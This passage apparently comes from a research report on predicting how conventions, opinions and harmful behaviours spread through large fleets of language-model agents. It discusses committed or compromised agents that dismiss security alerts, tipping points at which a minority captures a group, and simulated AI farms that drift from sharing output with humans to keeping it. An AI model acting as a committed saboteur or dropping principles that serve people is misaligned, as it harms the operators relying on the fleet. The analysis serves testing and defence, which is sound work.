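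For most combinations of model and word pair, the only lasting states are those in which every agent remembers just one of the two words. Each such state has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the population ends up there.

A simplified example shows how basins can produce a reversal. Suppose agents choose word A only 40% of the time until they have five interactions to remember. From then on, they choose A whenever at least two of their last five partners did. If a share x of the population has been choosing A, the chance that an agent chooses it next is

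1 − (1 − x)⁵ − 5x(1 − x)⁴

This exceeds x when x is between about 13% and 100%. A large population that starts at 40% is in A's basin, so it moves to A every time, even though each agent initially preferred B.

Chance matters more in small groups. Flint and colleagues found that a word with a small early lead quickly filled most agents' memories and became the convention. Early leads depend on the agents' first choices, so small groups tend to follow the initial preference. In large groups, early luck averages out, and the outcome depends on how agents respond to their memories. This could explain why Llama's preference reversed only once groups reached six agents.

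The equation also helps distinguish starting a convention from overturning one. In the preprint's analysis, either word in each of the eleven pairs could form a stable convention for GPT-4o and Phi-4. Large GPT-4o populations that start with empty memories always settle on "African", but if such a population had already settled on "White", a few agents using "African" would not change it. For Llama, an established "straight" convention was unstable, so a few agents using "gay" could change the whole population's choice. A test that starts with empty memories can therefore predict the convention of a new fleet without showing whether a rare deviation would spread through an existing one.

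All agents in each run used the same model, so the experiment measured the effect of population size rather than invasion by a different model. Flint and colleagues also chose word pairs known to reveal bias, so population size might matter less for other choices. When they let agents give short reasons for their words, the collective preference still appeared and grew with population size, but they did not establish whether reversals also occur in that version.

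### When every agent sees the whole group

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) found in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* that agreement becomes harder as groups grow. Each group started evenly split between two meaningless opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent received a list of all the others with their current opinions and chose its own. Agents had no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree. The researchers randomly swapped the two labels between steps to cancel out any preference for one label.

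Let m be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, so that m is 1 if all hold the first and 0 if the group is evenly split. For nearly all the models, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(βm)]

De Marzo and colleagues use a number β, the majority force, to measure how strongly agents follow the majority. At β = 0, agents choose at random. At β = 2, an agent that sees 75% of the group on one side joins that side 88% of the time.

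Below β = 1, a large group has no lasting majority. Above 1, one opinion gains a majority, but complete agreement requires more. If everyone else agrees, an agent still chooses the other opinion with probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, that makes about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at a time, which falls to one when

β = ½ ln N

If β is well below this value, the agents reach complete agreement only through an unlikely series of chance events, and the waiting time grows exponentially with N. The required β is about 2 for 50 agents, 3.5 for 1,000 and 5.4 for 50,000.

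For most models, β also fell as the list of opinions grew longer. De Marzo and colleagues define the critical group size as the size at which the falling β meets the rising requirement. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the requirement at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. Miscounting probably did not cause the decline, because simple counting did not get much worse with longer lists. The version published in 2026, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, also reports that the majority force falls with group size.

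In one demonstration, 150 Llama 3 70B agents failed to agree within ten updates per agent. The researchers split them by opinion and let each group try again. After repeated splits, the groups, including one of 25 agents, were small enough to stay in agreement.

The evidence is weakest for the largest groups. De Marzo and colleagues averaged most of their agreement times over five runs, but for GPT-4 Turbo they had only three runs with 500 agents and one with 1,000. More capable models generally had larger critical sizes, and the most capable model in the study dates from June 2024, so the critical sizes for today's models may be much larger.

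The critical size is also a limit on complete agreement, which may not be what a company cares about. The formula gives these approximate averages if β stays the same in a test and a fleet:

| Majority force β | Share holding the majority opinion | Dissenters among 50 | Dissenters among 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83% | 8.5 | 8,500 |
| 2 | 97.9% | 1 | 1,060 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 0.13 | 130 |

At β = 2, all 50 agents in a small test would often agree, but all 50,000 in a fleet almost never would, even though the average share of dissenters is the same. Testers should therefore record the share of dissenters, not just whether all the agents agreed.

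The dissenters would not necessarily start a takeover. At β = 2, each causes only about 0.17 further dissenters before changing its own opinion, so dissent keeps arising but does not spread through the group. Other agents might still copy a different kind of variant, or one the model already favours. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, later found that agents' choices depended on both the majority and a built-in preference for certain positions.

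If every agent in a fleet sees everyone's opinion, a test of 50 agents cannot establish whether 50,000 would agree, because the majority force, β, changes with fleet size. A tester could measure β without running the fleet by showing single agents increasingly long lists of opinions. But a list of 50,000 opinions might run to 250,000 tokens, so an operator would more likely show each agent a summary or a sample. The test should then use the same kind of summary or a sample of the same size.

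### Local and global information

In the naming game, an agent remembers five interactions whether the population has ten members or 10,000, so population size doesn't change how it responds to a given memory. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, a larger population lengthens the prompt and changes the agent's response, so a mean-field forecast based on a small group can fail.

The studies disagree partly because they define consensus differently. Flint and colleagues counted a population as agreeing once 98% of recent interactions were matches. That allows about 1% of agents to use the other word, or around 500 in a fleet of 50,000. De Marzo and colleagues required every agent to hold the same opinion. The incentives also differ, since only the naming game rewards agents for matching.

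In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) measured how the amount of local information affects whether an agent shares a political post. They told agents running the small model Mistral 7B how many of the accounts they followed had shared the post, then asked whether they would share it too. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, agents shared it at most 1% of the time, but when 20 of 100 had, they shared it 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post.

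Agents with more contacts needed a smaller percentage of those contacts to share a post before sharing it themselves. With 20 contacts, an agent became more likely than not to share a post once 28–34% of them had, compared with 8–12% for an agent with 152 contacts. An agent with 152 contacts would probably copy a rare behaviour that 15% of them had adopted, but an agent with 20 contacts probably would not.

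Baumann and Starnini then simulated networks of 1,000 agents. Their predictions based on responses measured for each number of contacts closely matched the live simulations, although two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. They had expected a close match because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers.

Measuring responses in one large group gave poor forecasts. The researchers applied the response of an agent with 155 contacts to every agent. They predicted that posts would spread through every network, even from the smallest starting group, when they matched agents by the share of contacts that had acted, but predicted almost no spread when they matched by the number of contacts that had acted. A larger test can therefore give a worse forecast if its agents see more peers than agents in the fleet do.

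A tester should match the number of peers each agent sees before deciding how many agents to run. If each agent in a fleet of 50,000 sees 20 others, a test in which each agent also sees 20 others is a better guide to their responses than one in which 1,000 agents all see each other. This can still take many measurements. Baumann and Starnini asked the model 200 times for each combination of the number of contacts and the number of earlier sharers, which comes to 20,000 answers for one post and an agent with 100 contacts.

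### Larger teams on harder tasks

Choosing between two words or opinions requires little cooperation. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the opinion experiment did not show that agents could work together on complex tasks. Other researchers have varied group size in tasks where agents need information from one another.

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026, *Can AI Agents Agree?*) had agents message everyone in their group and try to agree on a number. No agent preferred a particular number, yet larger groups reached valid agreement less often, even without hostile agents. Most failed groups stalled or ran out of time. Some of them might have agreed eventually, so a tester who increases the group size should also check whether a longer deadline changes the result.

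*Silo-Bench* (2026) tested teams of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 agents for up to 100 rounds of communication. The models largely failed to coordinate in teams of 50 and 100. Each configuration ran only once, so the results do not show how much performance varies between teams of the same size.

### From 10 to 80 coding agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested larger teams, of 10 to 80 agents, on an open-ended job. Each team had 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game for people to play. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. Every team used one of five Claude models: Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview.

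The researchers tried three prompts. One told agents to form teams, another specified what the teams should do, and the third made one agent the CEO. The results differed little between prompts, so the researchers averaged them.

One measure of coordination was the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) that agents had merged by the end. These changes don't affect the main version until someone merges them. The other measure was code sharing, the extent to which agents worked on files that others had also written.

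The share of pull requests that were merged fell as groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The group of 80 Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests (about 11 per agent) and the group of 80 Opus 4.6 agents opened 980 (about 12 per agent), but both groups left most of them open. Many changes conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them. The newer models merged most of their pull requests.

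Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Sonnet 5 agents, by contrast, worked on shared files and still merged a high share of their changes. None of the models produced a good game, so a high merge rate did not mean the team had succeeded.

A calculation shows why conflicts can rise so quickly. Suppose each agent has one open pull request, and any two requests have a 1% chance of conflicting. A given request then avoids all conflicts 91% of the time among 10 agents, 45% of the time among 80, and almost never among 50,000. If each agent shared files with only nine others, the figure would stay at 91% in a fleet of any size. A developer therefore needs to know both how many agents will run and how many will work on the same files to choose a useful test size.

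Results for one model may not apply to the next. A developer who had measured the decline with Opus 4.6 would have been too pessimistic about Opus 4.8, so developers need to repeat tests at several sizes after each major model update. A task that forces agents to edit the same files would also be a better test of models that normally avoid doing so.

Anthropic's agents also often made the same choices. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their code branch the same name. If that share held, 30,000 agents in a fleet of 50,000 would choose the same name. Such agents are not independent samples, so adding more identical copies to a test may reveal few new behaviours. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more because they will have different histories and will not all run the same model. A tester can reproduce some of that variety by giving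 agents different histories and start times.

Every agent within a group used the same model, so the experiment did not test whether a rare variant would spread. Still, a variant that travels through code would have fewer chances to spread among Opus 4.8 agents, which mostly kept to their own files, than among Sonnet 5 agents. A company that tested 80 Opus 4.8 agents and found that a harmful coding habit stayed in one agent's files would need to repeat the test before switching its fleet to Sonnet 5.

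## Forecasting how a committed minority shifts a population

In the previous section's experiments, every agent could change its choice. A faulty or compromised agent may instead be committed to one position, such as an agent instructed to close every security alert. Researchers have measured how many committed agents it takes to win over a group, and have begun to forecast their effect before they are added. A company that tests 50 agents and deploys 50,000 needs to know whether the outcome depends on the number of committed agents or on their share.

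### How large the minority must be

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured this in people. They recruited 194 participants online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Participants met in random pairs, and each typed a name for the same pictured face. Each gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Once a group had agreed on a name, a few people working for the researchers began to insist on a different one.

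The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25%. At the end, only 6% of the other participants on average were using the new name in groups where the minority failed, compared with at least 72% in groups where it succeeded. In one pair of groups, one more committed person was enough for the minority to succeed instead of fail.

The paper's *Supplementary Materials* (2018) describe a simulation in which each agent uses the name it has heard most often in its last 12 interactions. With 1,000 to 100,000 agents, the critical share, meaning the fraction of committed agents needed to shift the population, settled at 24.2%. That would be 12,100 agents in a fleet of 50,000. A group of 20 would need five committed agents, or 25%, because four make up only 20%. When agents remembered 100 interactions, the critical share was 40%, so agents with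 long records may be harder to shift. Centola and colleagues do not expect 25% to hold for all conventions.

Language models vary much more. Ashery and colleagues used the naming game with two letters and started each group in full agreement on one of them. They then looked for the smallest number of committed agents that could switch the group to the other letter. The "preferred" letter is the one that groups of that model usually choose when they start with empty memories:

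| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn the preferred letter | Needed to overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

The zero means that groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the less preferred letter without any committed agents. The measurements are also coarse, because one agent is about 4% of a group of 24, which is equivalent to 2,000 agents in a fleet of 50,000.

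In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) checked whether the critical share of committed agents changes with population size. In small groups, this share could vary considerably from run to run because a few chance encounters with committed agents can decide the outcome. As groups grew, it rose or fell depending on the model and the two words, then settled at a value that no longer depended on size. A small test can therefore overestimate or underestimate the critical share, but results from a large enough test apply to any larger well-mixed population.

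The critical share also depends on which alternative the committed agents promote. In one population of DeepSeek agents, a 3% minority could move the group from one word to another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. When committed agents can't replace a convention directly, they may still be able to do it in two steps, by moving the group first to a third word and then to their target. Fewer than 10% of the two-step routes needed a smaller total commitment than the direct one. Even so, a tester who tries only one alternative could miss the route that works.

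The critical share also depends on where the committed agents are in the network. Passaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on a network in which a few hubs had many more partners than the rest. The median critical share was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest partners. A well-mixed test has no hubs, so it cannot show this difference.

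In these simulations, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 overturned the convention that Llama 3.1 agents preferred less for six of nine word pairs. These counts are approximate because the search method was too coarse to measure such small numbers exactly. One agent in 10,000 is the same share as the five variants in the opening example, so even variants that rare could overturn a convention this fragile. A test of 50 agents could reveal the weakness, since a single planted agent makes up 2% of the group.

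Committed agents can also keep a group from agreeing without winning it over. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10% of the agents committed hardly moved the average opinion, but the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100% to zero with a Llama model and from 91% to 70% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A test that measured only whether the minority's position had won would have missed this effect.

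### Groups that stay captured

A tester can measure the response function to predict the critical share without trying every number of committed agents. De Marzo and colleagues did this in their 2026 study of nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, mostly on political and social questions. They again showed one agent at a time a list of the others' opinions, this time using groups of 50 agents.

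As in the earlier opinion experiment, m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. For almost all combinations of model and opinion pair, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½ × {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here β is again the majority force, and the new term, h, measures the agents' built-in preference for the first opinion. A preference of h = 0.2 has the same effect as moving another 10% of the group to that opinion. If a quarter of the group holds the first opinion and β is 2, an agent chooses that opinion 12% of the time when h is zero and 23% of the time when h is 0.2.

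When β is large and h is small, a group can hold on to an opinion that its members would not have settled on from an even start. This metastable state exists in a large group if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met the condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

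De Marzo and colleagues tested this boundary on 20 random opinion pairs per model. They started groups with 95% of agents holding the opinion the model was biased against and ran each case ten times. The groups mostly kept that opinion when the formula predicted a metastable state and switched to the other one when it did not.

They then added committed agents and later withdrew them. Groups of 50 Gemma agents normally preferred "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification". When 35 agents committed to the second position joined, the group switched to it and did not switch back after they left. On renewable energy, even adding 225 committed agents to the 50 regular ones changed the group's opinion only temporarily. No individual agent remembered the committed agents in either case. The first group kept its new opinion because each agent kept seeing a list in which most others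 held it.

Flint and colleagues found a similar effect in their naming game. When three words were available and a direct change was possible, the committed agents could often stop early and the population would still complete the change. An operator who finds and removes the committed agents may therefore be too late to stop the change.

To check whether the response function changes with group size, De Marzo and colleagues measured it again for three models and three opinion pairs in groups of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500. The curve kept its shape, β stayed about the same or rose slightly, and h tended to shrink towards zero. These trends would make larger groups at least as easy to trap in a metastable state. In the earlier experiment, however, β fell for most models as the list grew, so a tester should measure the trend for the model in use. De Marzo and colleagues measured the actual tipping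 points only in groups of 50.

### The same ratio in a test and a fleet

The response function gives the critical number of committed agents for a population of any size. Let z be the number of committed agents divided by the number of regular agents, and suppose all the committed agents hold the first opinion. If m describes the regular agents alone, the balance of opinion that each agent sees is

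M = (m + z) / (1 + z)

The regular agents settle where their opinions reproduce themselves, which means

m = tanh[β(M + h)]

When β = 2, h = 0 and there are no committed agents, a group that has settled on the second opinion has about 98% of its agents holding it. Adding committed agents lowers this percentage gradually until z reaches about 0.19, where 82% of the regular agents still hold the second opinion. With any more committed agents, the equation has no solution in which the second opinion keeps its majority, and the whole group moves to the first.

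A ratio of 0.19 means about 10 committed agents for 50 regular ones, but about 9,500 for 50,000. In both cases, committed agents make up around 16% of the combined population. A fixed number of them therefore matters less as the fleet grows. The ten agents that would win over the test group would make up only about one in 5,000 agents in the larger fleet.

When committed agents are only a tiny share of the group, each one accounts for an average of about 0.2 converted regular agents at any moment, regardless of group size. Close to the critical ratio, the average rises to about 0.8. The five variants in the opening example would therefore produce about one extra dissenter among 50,000 agents. They would matter more if they could recruit others or copy themselves, because their number could then grow.

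The fixed number is also a poor guide when one cause affects many agents. If a faulty update turned 20% of the fleet into committed agents, z would be 0.25 whether the fleet had 500 agents or 50,000. The company would need to know how many agents could fail together as well as how often a single agent fails.

The critical ratio comes from an equation that ignores chance, but chance can tip a small group before the ratio is reached. With 8 committed agents and 50 regular ones, z is 0.16, below the threshold. Under the same response function, chance would still bring half the regular agents to the new opinion after about 60 rounds on average (a round gives each regular agent one update on average). With 80 committed agents and 500 regular ones, the ratio is the same, but the average wait is roughly 170,000 rounds. A long test with 50 regular agents could therefore underestimate the committed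 share needed to capture a fleet.

De Marzo and colleagues may also have measured the tipping points inaccurately. They changed the number of committed agents step by step and allowed 50 updates after each step, or about one per regular agent. Groups change slowly near a tipping point, so some may have needed more time to switch. The measured tipping points still followed the predicted ones closely across models and opinion pairs.

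### A forecast made before the attack

Magistrali and Shani's study is the closest direct test of whether a small group predicts a larger one. They calibrated a response function on groups of 12 with no committed agents, then recorded their forecasts before running the attacks. All the groups used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. In the main scenario, the evidence for dismissing a security alert was fairly good but not conclusive, and honest agents dismissed it about 54% of the time.

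Each agent remembered its last five interactions. The forecast had four steps:

1. From twelve groups of honest agents, calculate g(d), the average chance that an agent dismisses the alert when d of its last five partners did.
2. Suppose honest agents dismiss with probability m and k of the N agents are committed to dismissing. The chance that an honest agent's partner dismisses is then q = [k + (N − k − 1)m] / (N − 1).
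3. Use q to calculate how often an agent will remember 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 dismissals, treating the five partners as independent. Averaging g(d) over these cases gives F(m), the dismissal rate that the group produces in response to m.
4. Find the value of m at which F(m) = m. This is the forecast.

The forecasts for 2, 4 and 5 committed agents among 12 used a slightly simpler version of step 2 that counted an agent as its own possible partner. This table compares forecasts with the honest agents' average dismissal probability during the attack:

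| Agents in the group | Committed agents | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 12 | 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 12 | 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |
| 24 | 8 | 65.8% | 63.3% |
| 24 | 12 | 71.0% | 68.1% |
| 48 | 16 | 65.6% | 62.6% |
| 48 | 24 | 70.7% | 67.4% |

The errors were below 0.8 percentage points for the three groups of 12 and at most 3.3 points for the groups of 24 and 48, within the 5-point limit that Magistrali and Shani had set in advance. The response function used no data from the attacks, but Magistrali and Shani had already seen the results for 1, 3 and 6 committed agents when they chose this type of model, so the test was not completely blind.

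The 5-point limit was also easy to meet, since guessing 65% every time would have passed for all three groups of 12. That guess was off by 2.9 points on average, compared with 0.6 for the response function, so measuring the function did add information. The function's small errors are better evidence for the method than its meeting the limit.

The results depended almost entirely on the share of committed agents, which made forecasting larger groups even easier. In another set of groups of 12 with 6 committed agents, the honest agents averaged 68.8%. Using that figure to forecast the result for 24 committed agents among 48 would have given an error of 1.4 points, less than half the response function's error. The experiment therefore supports the rule that, in this task, the same share of committed agents produces about the same average in groups of 12, 24 and 48.

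It provides less evidence about rare variants, because committed agents made up at least a third of every larger group that had any. Testing whether one committed agent in 48 has the predicted effect would have been closer to the company's problem but much harder, since under the fitted response function that agent would raise the average by less than one percentage point.

### Where the forecasts failed

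Magistrali and Shani also calculated narrower bands that should have contained the observed average 95% of the time, but in 8 of 12 conditions the observed average fell below the band. Two of the eight were fresh repeats of other conditions on the same computer setup. The forecasts were therefore consistently too high, even where the error was small. In the larger groups under attack, most of the error arose because agents responded less strongly than agents in the calm groups that remembered the same number of dismissals.

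The errors were much larger in a second scenario, where one minor log entry was missing and honest agents dismissed the alert only about a quarter of the time. When six of the 12 agents were committed, the forecasts for the end of the attack were 43% after five rounds and 48% after thirty. The observed figures were 58% and 60%.

One likely reason is a lack of data. In the calm groups for this scenario, the researchers recorded only 97 decisions by agents that remembered four dismissals and 11 by agents that remembered five, but these memories become common during an attack. The shortage would be worse for behaviour that is almost absent before deployment, because researchers observing normal operation would hardly ever see how agents react when most of their partners behave that way.

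A tester could try to fill the gap by giving a single agent invented histories. Magistrali and Shani did this, but in the main scenario their forecast for a group without committed agents was 18 percentage points too high. Real histories differ from invented ones in the order of events and in what the agent itself did. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) similarly argues that, for a group with many neighbours, a tester has to use interactions with many neighbours to measure how far an agent moves towards a neighbour's opinion. Planting different numbers of committed agents in small groups would be a better way to collect the missing data, but the forecast would then no longer rely only on calm operation.

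The forecast was also wrong when committed agents argued for their actions, because the response function counts only actions. In a scenario with an explicit rule against dismissing the alert, honest agents dismissed it about 1% of the time when six committed agents did so without giving reasons. When the committed agents also gave reasons, the rate rose to almost 5%, and the forecast was 3.9 points too low. That error is within a 5-point limit, even though the true rate was several times the forecast. For rare and harmful actions, testers should therefore also check the relative error.

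All the method's successful forecasts come from one small model and one family of security tasks. Magistrali and Shani screened models from the Qwen, Gemma and Phi families, but in most scenarios these gave almost the same answer every time, which left too little variation to calibrate a response function.

### Why one group recovers and another does not

Magistrali and Shani's groups recovered after an attack, while many of De Marzo and colleagues' groups stayed captured. The difference comes from the slope of the response function, which is how much an agent's chance of choosing an action rises when the share of others choosing it rises by one percentage point.

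If the slope is above 1 near an even split, a small lead grows. At β = 2 and h = 0, the slope there is 2, so when the share agents see rises from 50% to 51%, each agent's chance of joining that side rises by about two points, which increases the share further. The lead grows until nearly everyone agrees and the curve flattens. A group can therefore settle on either side, and removing the committed agents does not reverse the shift.

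If the slope is below 1 everywhere, the response function crosses the line F(m) = m only once, so there is only one steady state. In Magistrali and Shani's groups, the slope at that state was 0.47 without committed agents. A temporary rise of 10 points in the dismissal rate would cause a further rise of 4.7 points, then 2.2, then 1.0, and so on until the effect faded. Under constant pressure, these further rises add up and nearly double the direct effect, but they fade when the pressure ends.

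The recovery experiments fit this account. Magistrali and Shani replaced six committed agents with new honest ones after either 5 or 30 rounds. Thirty rounds later, the average dismissal rate was 52.9% after the 5-round attack and 53.1% after the 30-round attack, close to the 53.7% forecast for a group that had never been attacked. A group with two stable states could have stayed near the higher level after the longer attack.

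Groups can meet the criterion for capture again even after the average recovers. When Magistrali and Shani removed the six committed agents without replacing them, all four groups of six remaining agents later did so. Even without any attack, 4 of 16 groups of 12 met the criterion at some point, but none of the ten groups of 24 or 48 did. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with these episodes being chance fluctuations that become rarer as groups grow.

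The two studies also agree on Llama 3.1 8B, the only model they share. De Marzo and colleagues found that it follows majorities only weakly, and in the other study its groups returned to "gender self-identification" even when they started almost entirely on the other side. In the three model families where De Marzo and colleagues compared sizes, the larger model usually followed majorities more strongly (a higher β). That Llama groups recovered is therefore weak evidence that groups of more capable agents would.

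It is also uncertain whether the slope was below 1 everywhere in Magistrali and Shani's own groups. They calculated an upper limit of 0.904 for the fitted curve's slope, but the 95% interval for this limit runs from 0.78 to 1.02. The limit also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. They ran the groups at 0.7, but at 0.5 the calculated limit would be 1.03, so the method could no longer rule out a second stable state. They did not run groups at 0.5, and a limit above 1 does not prove that a second state exists. Still, a company that tested its agents at one temperature and deployed them at a lower one could lose the guarantee of recovery.

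The slope also determines how much a few committed agents affect a large fleet. With the measured slope of 0.47, each committed agent causes about 0.4 extra dismissals by honest agents at any moment, so the five variants in a fleet of 50,000 would cause about two. At the same dismissal rate, each committed agent would cause about four if the slope were 0.9 and almost nine if it were 0.95. Near a slope of 1, a small calibration error can change the forecast severalfold, and can also change whether the fleet is predicted to recover at all.

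## Language-model agents under selection and imitation

The committed agents in the previous section influenced their peers but did not multiply. In other experiments, successful agents leave copies, or agents imitate what worked for their peers. None of these experiments compares population sizes directly, so the effect of N has to be inferred from their models and update rules.

### A farming economy with inherited rules

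The farming economy that Chassang simulated has 100 farms. A language model, gpt-6-luna, makes each farm's decisions, guided by a short list of written principles called its constitution. Half the farms grow barley and half grow hops, and a farm needs a partner with the other crop to make beer. A run lasts 100 rounds, each with five steps:

1. Planting: each farm chooses between two kinds of seed.
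2. Trading: the simulation pairs barley and hops farms at random. Each farm sees its partner's principles, and both must agree to trade.
3. Sharing: each farm sends part of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion.
4. Rewriting: with a 25% chance per farm, the model overwrites one principle using only the events of the latest round. It then revises every farm's whole constitution.
5. Replacement: 40 farms close. Copies of existing farms take their places, with odds proportional to the beer each farm invested.

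A farm that shares more with humans therefore leaves fewer copies of itself. Chassang compared four constitutions, running ten simulations of each in which all 100 farms started with that constitution. Altruists return at least half their beer to humans. Enforcers do the same and also refuse partners that do not commit to returning at least 40%. Norm enforcers also refuse partners that are not equally selective about their own partners. Pragmatic norm enforcers follow the same rules as norm enforcers but relax them when sharing becomes rare.

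| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Trades that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Norm enforcers sent humans a larger share than enforcers did (p = 0.059), but hardly more beer, because they refused so many trades. These figures are totals for whole runs, and sharing declined over time under every constitution. Under the first three constitutions, it fell to about 6% in the last 20 rounds. Ten runs per constitution with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, gave the same ranking.

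### Safe from one invader, lost in the long run

To explain the decline, Chassang reduced the economy to strict farms (the norm enforcers) and selfish farms, which keep all their beer. Strict farms trade only with each other, so selfish farms can trade only among themselves. If strict farms share half their output and selfish farms make up a fraction u of the population, a selfish farm invests u on average and a strict farm invests 0.5 × (1 − u). Selfish farms do better only when u is above one third.

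In an infinite population, a rare selfish type stays far below that threshold and dies out. In a finite population without rewriting, it could still cross the threshold by luck. Chassang's process replaces one farm at a time, as the Moran process does, so the general fixation formula applies. With j selfish farms, the odds of losing one rather than gaining one are

γ(j) = (1 − s) × (N − j)/j

where s is the share sent to humans. The products of these odds are the terms of a binomial expansion, and they add up to (2 − s)^(N−1). A single selfish farm therefore takes over with probability (2 − s)^(−(N−1)), which is 1.5^(−(N−1)) when s is one half. For a single strict farm among selfish ones, the probability is (1/3)^(N−1).

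If farms switch type only rarely, and equally often in both directions, these two probabilities also give the long-run share of time with strict farms, as they did for the note-format game:

| Farms | Selfish farm takes over | Strict farm takes over | Long-run time with strict farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 3.7% | 11% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 0.005% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 2 × 10^(−9) | 4 × 10^(−24) | 2 × 10^(−15) |
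| 100 | 4 × 10^(−18) | 6 × 10^(−48) | 2 × 10^(−30) |

A selfish farm beats the neutral benchmark only in populations of four or fewer. Strict farms still lose in the long run, because they are even less likely to take over a selfish population. They would have to spread against selection through two thirds of the population, compared with one third for selfish farms. The selfish state is therefore stochastically stable.

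But with 100 farms, the strict state would outlast any real deployment, because it would take about 3 × 10^17 separate selfish farms, on average, to produce one takeover. The formula slightly overstates the risk because it gives a lone selfish farm a 1/N chance of meeting its own kind. In the game, its partner is always another farm, which would refuse to trade.

### Why sharing collapsed anyway

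Chassang's simulation overwrote a principle on about 25 of the 100 farms each round, or 2,500 times per run. Even if every change had created a lone selfish farm, the formula would predict a takeover in only about one in 10^14 runs, but sharing collapsed within 100 rounds.

The formula requires changes to be rare enough that the population becomes uniform again before the next one. In the simulation, many farms changed in every round, so selfish farms could together approach the threshold without any single one multiplying that far. The simulation's changes were also biased, whereas the formula assumes that farms become strict as often as they become selfish. Chassang calls this assumption optimistic because there are many more ways to weaken a principle in a text than to rediscover it.

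Adding one-way loss to the two-type model, with 40% of farms replaced per round, gives an estimate of how much rewriting would be enough. If 2.5% of strict farms turn selfish each round, selection holds the selfish share at about 7%. Above a loss of about 4.3% per round, selection cannot keep the selfish share below the threshold. At 7.5%, selfish farms become the majority after 12 rounds.

The simulation's rate was in this region. A constitution has up to ten slots, and overwriting picks one at random, so it removes the sharing principle from about 2.5% of farms per round. In about 7.5% of farms, it removes one of the norm enforcers' three principles on sharing and trading. The general revision of every constitution can weaken these principles further. These rates are only a rough guide, because a farm that loses one principle does not become fully selfish at once.

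The effect of population size depends on which of these two causes is at work. If changes are rare, a takeover depends on luck, and strict farms are far safer in a population of 100 than in one of ten. If agents rewrite their instructions often, and with enough bias to overcome selection, population size hardly affects the outcome. The shares in a fleet of 50,000 would then follow the same path as in the calculation above, and a test with a population of 100 would predict them well as long as it reproduced how often agents rewrite their instructions and in which direction.

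Overwriting alone would account for much of the decline. If every farm returned half its beer until it lost its sharing principle, and none afterwards, humans would receive about 18% of the beer over 100 rounds. The altruists' 14% is below this figure, as expected if selection favoured farms that had stopped sharing. Humans received more than 18% under the other constitutions, so the trading rules in those constitutions slowed the loss.

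### Strict only when in the majority

Pragmatic norm enforcers avoid the strict farms' main weakness. In the theoretical version, they trade with everyone and keep all their beer while in the minority, so they do as well as selfish farms. Once in the majority, they trade only with each other, and once in a large majority, they also share with humans. Chassang proved that, for suitable thresholds, a population of any size spends at least half its time with them in the long run if changes are rare and equally frequent in both directions.

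With the thresholds used in one of Chassang's calculations, a single pragmatic farm among nine selfish ones has a 14% chance of taking over, compared with 10% for a neutral variant. A selfish farm among nine pragmatic ones has a 0.15% chance. Ten farms would spend about 99% of their time in the pragmatic state and 0.2% in the strict one. A larger population makes the pragmatic state even more dominant. In the language-model runs, however, pragmatic farms also lost their principles through rewriting, but more slowly.

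All these rules depend on farms recognising one another's type. Language models can do this fairly well for simple programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, the best model read a strategy's code and correctly predicted in 88% of cases whether it would keep cooperating with a cooperative partner. If strict farms misjudged 12% of partners in either direction, they would refuse some of their own kind and trade with some selfish farms, and the selfish farms' threshold would fall from 33% to 22%. With an error rate above about 27%, even a rare selfish farm would do better than the strict farms. A test with easily recognised variants could therefore make enforcement look much safer than it would be in a fleet.

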